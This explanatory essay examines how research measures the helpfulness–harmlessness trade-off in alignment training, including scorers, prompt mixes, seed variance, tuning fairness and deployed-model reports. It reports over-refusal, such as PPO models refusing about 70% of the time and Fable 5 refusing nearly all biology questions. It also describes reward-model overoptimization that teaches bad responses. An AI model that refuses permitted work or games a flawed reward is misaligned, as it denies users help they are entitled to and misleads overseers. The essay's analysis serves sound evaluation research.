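Human ratings have problems too. People often disagree about which response is more harmless, as the BeaverTails annotators did, so a serious test would need several people to rate each pair. The instructions given to raters matter as much as those given to a judging model. If one of two responses about yogurt is a refusal, someone who has to choose the less harmful one may well pick the refusal, unless the instructions allow a tie.

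### The case for reward models

Reward models can grade every response at every weight, for several methods and training runs, at little cost. They also always give the same response the same score, so other researchers can repeat the measurement exactly. A judging model may change when its provider updates it, and a new group of human raters may disagree with the last one.

A training scorer's scores also contain information about what people prefer. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score rose along with the training score until the model had drifted some distance from its starting point. A training scorer may therefore be a fair guide for a lightly tuned model, but you can't tell from its score alone when the gold score has begun to fall.

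Rankings of methods may be more reliable than the scores. MAESTRO stayed ahead under new reward models, and PLC stayed first under a judging model. Tan and colleagues also added errors to the training scores of 30% of each batch, and their method got worse but stayed ahead of ordinary weighted training. Those errors were largely random, but the error in the yogurt case was systematic. The reward model repeatedly favoured the same kind of bad response, so training could teach the language model to produce it.

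A stable ranking is enough for a researcher choosing between two training methods. It isn't enough to show that a higher harmlessness weight makes a model safer, because a fault in a shared reward model can push every method toward the wrong behavior without changing their order. On Anthropic's prompts, MAESTRO kept its lead even though every method's harmlessness-heavy settings, including its own, had become worse on both objectives.

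## How far do the results carry beyond the test conditions?

Even perfectly accurate scores would describe only the models, prompts and replies tested. Most of the studies grade single replies from small open models, but people use much larger models, often for long conversations or for work that involves searching the web and running code.

### The usual test bed

Lee and colleagues' experiments, published in October 2026, are typical. They start from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a 2023 model, and train small adapters instead of all its parameters. The reward models have under a billion parameters, and each reply is limited to 128 tokens. These choices reduce the computation needed. Training MAESTRO once takes about nine hours on one graphics processor, so the researchers could repeat their experiments.

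Chen and colleagues use newer models and a less restrictive set-up. For helpfulness and harmlessness, they train all the parameters of Qwen3 and Gemma 3, allow replies of up to 2,048 tokens and score them with 7-billion-parameter models. They start from two versions of each model, one that its developer had trained to follow instructions and one without that training. But both models have only 4 billion parameters, and the instruction-trained Qwen3 doesn't write out its reasoning before it answers. They use the larger Llama 3.1 only in the tests on summaries. The prompts come from the group behind BeaverTails, so the study tests new model families on the same kinds of request.

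A limit on reply length can change what a scorer sees. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a user asks a Gemma model for slang terms for adult films. RACO's reply opens with a long refusal, then offers to discuss how critics and scholars write about such films. A rival method's reply opens with a disclaimer and a few ordinary terms, and gives the vulgar ones near the end. If the researchers had stopped both replies at 128 tokens, the scorer would have missed the useful part of the first and the worst part of the second. Liang and colleagues had a similar problem in their human evaluation and asked the volunteers to ignore sentences that broke off.

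It is hard to predict how a much larger model would behave. The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness was milder in Bai and colleagues' larger reward models, so tests on small models may exaggerate it. But reward models only score responses, and none of these studies traced the same trade-off curve on models of very different sizes.

### How the mix of prompts moves the curve

The mix of prompts can change a trade-off curve even if the model's responses to each prompt stay the same. Suppose a developer raises the harmlessness weight from 0.5 to 0.8. On innocent prompts, the model's tone becomes a little more careful: average helpfulness falls from 2.0 to 1.9 and harmlessness rises from 1.0 to 1.4. On dangerous prompts, the model switches from answering to refusing, so helpfulness falls from 1.0 to −2.0 and harmlessness rises from −1.0 to 2.0. If p is the share of dangerous prompts,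 the overall average for either objective is

(1 − p) × average on innocent prompts + p × average on dangerous prompts

| Dangerous prompts | Helpfulness at 0.5 | Helpfulness at 0.8 | Harmlessness at 0.5 | Harmlessness at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.95 | 1.71 | 0.90 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.50 | −0.05 | 0 | 1.70 |
| 95% | 1.05 | −1.81 | −0.90 | 1.97 |

The share of dangerous prompts in the test affects the results so much that someone comparing two plots of the same model might think they showed different models. When 5% of the prompts are dangerous, the model gains half a point of harmlessness and loses only a quarter of a point of helpfulness. When 95% are dangerous, it loses nearly three points of helpfulness, and the two settings are about seven times as far apart on the plot.

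A test set full of dangerous prompts also favours refusing. If 95% of the prompts are dangerous, a model that refuses everything responds correctly 95% of the time. A model that answers 98% of innocent prompts and refuses 80% of dangerous ones scores only 81%. If just 5% of the prompts are dangerous, the first model scores 5% and the second 97%.

The share of harmful prompts in a test set affects the published curves, and BeaverTails prompts are mostly harmful while Anthropic's are mixed. Liang and colleagues built two separate sets for their GPT-4o judge. They tested harmlessness with 300 prompts from each of three collections of harmful or toxic conversations. They tested helpfulness with 300 each from PKU-SafeRLHF, TruthfulQA and UltraFeedback, a general collection. This is better than using one set for both, but about a third of the helpfulness prompts still come from a safety dataset.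 If researchers published results for harmless and harmful prompts separately, a developer could calculate the average for any expected mix of users.

Innocent and dangerous prompts usually differ in topic as well as purpose, so a model could separate them just by avoiding certain subjects. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) addresses this by grouping benign, malicious and "dual-use" versions of roughly the same task, where "dual-use" means that the answer could serve a legitimate or a harmful goal. The benchmark tests whether the model adjusts the amount and kind of help it gives across the three versions. An evaluator could run these groups at several harmlessness weights to see whether a higher weight makes the model more discerning, so that it helps less with the malicious version only, or just more reluctant, so that it helps less with all three.

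Some users write prompts to get around a model's training, and a curve measured on ordinary prompts gives little indication of how well a model would resist them at any weight.

### Chance and unequal tuning

Training the same method twice produces somewhat different models, because the random seed affects details such as which responses the model samples. Lee and colleagues trained each of the five methods in their main comparison with five seeds, so readers can judge which differences are larger than chance alone would likely produce. For harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, MAESTRO led Bone Soups by about 1.1 in hypervolume, and the standard deviations between runs were only 0.22 and 0.11, so the lead is very unlikely to be luck. For humour and helpfulness, Rewards-in-Context scored 4.55 ± 0.49 and Panacea 4.46 ± 0.09. If results are normally distributed around these averages,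 an experiment with one run of each would put Rewards-in-Context ahead only about 57% of the time.

Most of Liang and colleagues' results come from a single run, but they did repeat the training that produces their helpfulness and harmlessness vectors with three seeds and compare the vectors' directions. With DPO, the average cosine similarity between seeds was 0.999 for both vectors on the 8-billion-parameter Llama. With PPO, it was only 0.26 for helpfulness and 0.21 for harmlessness, so each run had changed the parameters in a largely different direction. Models with different parameters can still behave alike, and PPO led to frequent refusals on all three starting models, so frequent refusals would probably recur in another run, though the rate of about 70% could easily change.

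Chen and colleagues also give no error bars for the win rates from their GPT-5.1 judge. The win rates for a helpfulness weight of 0.8 all match counts out of 83 prompts, with a tie counting as half a win. If they used 83 prompts, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. Four of the eight win rates at that weight are between 53% and 55%, so RACO may be no better than the other methods in those four comparisons. Its best result, 77%, is much harder to explain by chance.

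More seeds and prompts don't make a comparison fair if one method gets better tuning than another. Lee and colleagues had no code for Panacea or MO-ODPO that ran in their set-up, so they rebuilt both methods and chose the settings on data they kept out of the final test. This was a reasonable effort, but when a rebuilt method does poorly, as MO-ODPO did, the rebuilding may be the cause. MAESTRO shared its main training settings with Rewarded Soups and Bone Soups, which makes those two comparisons fairer.

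Chen and colleagues trained every method mostly with the default settings of a standard software library. RACO has an additional setting for how strongly it corrects conflicts between objectives, which they chose separately for different kinds of model: 0.4 for the instruction-trained Qwen, 0.7 for the instruction-trained Gemma and 0.8 for the versions without instruction training. This kind of tuning is normal, but it gives RACO more chances to score well by luck. If five settings are equally good and a researcher keeps the one that scores best, its score will typically be about 1.2 standard deviations above the true average. If scores varied between runs as much as MAESTRO's do, that would add about 0.26 to the hypervolume without any real improvement.

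Tuning data must also be separate from training data, because a setting chosen on training prompts may look better than it would on new ones. Lee and colleagues left out Bone Soups' extrapolation step because the released code had this overlap, but tuning the step on new prompts would have been fairer to the method.

Lee and colleagues weakened MAESTRO's drift penalty to correct for its stronger effect on a single model, and the curve improved. In the same runs, they also raised the training algorithm's drift target, and they acknowledge that this may explain part of the improvement.

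A repeatable comparison would give every method the same starting model, training data, prompts, weights, reply limit and scorers. Researchers would tune each method on separate data, with the same number of attempts for each, then train it at least five times with the chosen settings. They would report the variation between runs and publish all the responses so that others could grade them again with a new scorer.

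Publishing everything can conflict with safety. Chen and colleagues released their code but withheld any trained models they didn't find safe in their own tests. If those are mostly the models that favour helpfulness, outsiders will have trouble checking the results for those models without repeating the training.

### What else changes with the weight

Training on helpfulness and harmlessness can alter qualities that have no weight at all. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a rule for how one objective changes in a small training step:

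change in the objective ≈ η × its covariance with the weighted return

Here η (eta) is the size of the step. The covariance is positive if, among the model's own responses to a prompt, those with a higher weighted return also tend to score higher on that objective. With two weighted objectives, it equals

helpfulness weight × covariance with helpfulness + harmlessness weight × covariance with harmlessness

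The same calculation works for a quality that has no weight of its own, such as length. Suppose length has a covariance of 0.6 with helpfulness, because detailed answers are longer, and −0.4 with harmlessness, because refusals are short. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, the weighted sum is 0.4, and training makes responses longer. With the weights swapped, the sum is −0.2, and training makes them shorter. The covariances also shift as the model changes, so a quality can improve early in training and get worse later.

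Lu and Jiang tested this kind of interference on mathematics problems, rewarding accuracy, short answers and clear reasoning, but not harmlessness. They compared seven existing ways of combining objectives, and on some models none improved all three qualities. When they trained an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters on the ordinary weighted sum, accuracy quickly fell as answers became shorter and seemed clearer. A slightly larger Qwen3 could improve on all three under the same training. A side effect found in one model may therefore not appear in another of similar size.

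Longer responses are a common side effect because people often rate them higher. In 60% of the summary pairs that Chen and colleagues used, the better summary was also the longer one. Model judges can add to the effect. Liang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o tended to reward complete answers, while their volunteers cared more about whether the first sentences addressed the question. If helpfulness rises with its weight, evaluators should therefore check how much of the rise remains among responses of similar length.

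There is less evidence on knowledge and honesty. Liang and colleagues found that commonsense scores held up at moderate strengths of their vectors. They also used a reward model to score honesty, defined as recognising the limits of one's knowledge. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama, adding the helpfulness and harmlessness vectors raised the honesty score from −1.58 to −1.17, but adding the counselling vector as well lowered it to −1.86.

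The broadest measurements of side effects come from a study of a related technique, activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs. Like a weight, the steering usually has an adjustable strength. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to make two Gemma 2 models express 500 concepts, and measured the effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness and other abilities. They also tested ordinary prompting and small adapters. The table shows some of their results for the 2-billion-parameter model, with each quality graded from 0 to 2. Relevance means how directly the response addresses the user's request.

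| Method | Gain in the concept, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages | Loss of fluency, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Small adapters | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR (learned steering) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| DiffMean (simple steering) | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 |

Side effects generally grew with the strength of the steering, though weak steering sometimes improved other abilities. On both models, any activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than the written prompt also caused more damage overall. In Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, most methods produced the concept about as well as in English, but their responses usually became less relevant.

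Expressing a concept is a different task from balancing helpfulness against harmlessness, so these numbers don't carry over directly, but the test design does. A researcher could test knowledge, mathematics, fluency and honesty at every weight, in more than one language. Testing only at equal weights could miss damage at the extreme weights, where training most strongly favours one objective.

### What developers report about deployed models

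Large AI companies also have to balance helpfulness and harmlessness, but their published methods and results look quite different. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a change in how the company trains models to handle risky requests. In ordinary refusal training, a model learns to judge whether a request is harmful and then either answer or decline. Safe-completion training bases the reward on the response instead, with unsafe responses losing reward in proportion to how severe the harm is. The model earns reward for helping directly or indirectly, for example by suggesting a safe alternative.

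If safe responses carry no penalty, this works more like a limit on harm than a weight on harmlessness. For the question about locked doors, it could favour the cautious answer over both the full answer and the refusal.

OpenAI compared GPT-5, which was trained with safe completions, with its earlier model o3. GPT-5 was safer on dual-use prompts, its remaining failures were less severe, and it was much more helpful. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone can't establish that safe completions caused the improvement, though OpenAI reports that the method also did better in controlled experiments. The comparison is between training methods, so it doesn't measure how a model's behaviour changes as helpfulness or harmlessness is given more weight.

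Anthropic publishes a system card describing its tests of each new model. The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports high rates of harmless responses to single harmful requests, and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Behaviour in longer conversations was similar to that of the previous version, Opus 4.8. However, in conversations about harm reduction, the new model's replies were sometimes longer and more detailed than Anthropic wanted. A simple count of harmful answers and refusals could miss that problem.

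The choice of prompts also matters in the results for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In the models' June 2026 card, Anthropic reports very low over-refusal on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias, along with some worse responses to discussions of suicide and self-harm. But an outside testing company, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

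Fable 5 has classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or about copying the model's abilities, and pass them to Opus 4.8. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early estimate that more than 95% of sessions involve no switch to Opus 4.8. Results from a test set of biology questions would therefore be a very poor guide to the average session, and a biologist would learn very little from results averaged over all sessions.

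Testers also have to decide what counts as a refusal when a second model answers. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the answers from Opus 4.8 and one that counted every switch to that model as a failure. Another testing company, Artificial Analysis, published only blended scores.

The balance in a deployed product also depends on these classifiers, as well as on the model's training. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, the two later products use the same underlying model, but only Fable has the added classifiers. Anthropic can therefore make one product refuse more than the other without training a separate model that gives harmlessness more weight.

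The developers' reports don't plot the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness as a curve. They test each model under a few conditions at most, such as with and without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a company places before the user's messages). Anthropic found that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt made Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did without a system prompt. The reports describe system prompts, classifiers and the choice of model as controls, but they don't describe a numerical weight on harmlessness that a user can set.

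An outside tester could still plot a rough curve for a deployed model by writing several system prompts, from permissive to strict, and measuring harmful answers and needless refusals under each. The differences in strictness between prompts would have no fixed size, so the tester could compare the results with a research curve only by the behaviour at each point, not by the weights used in the research.
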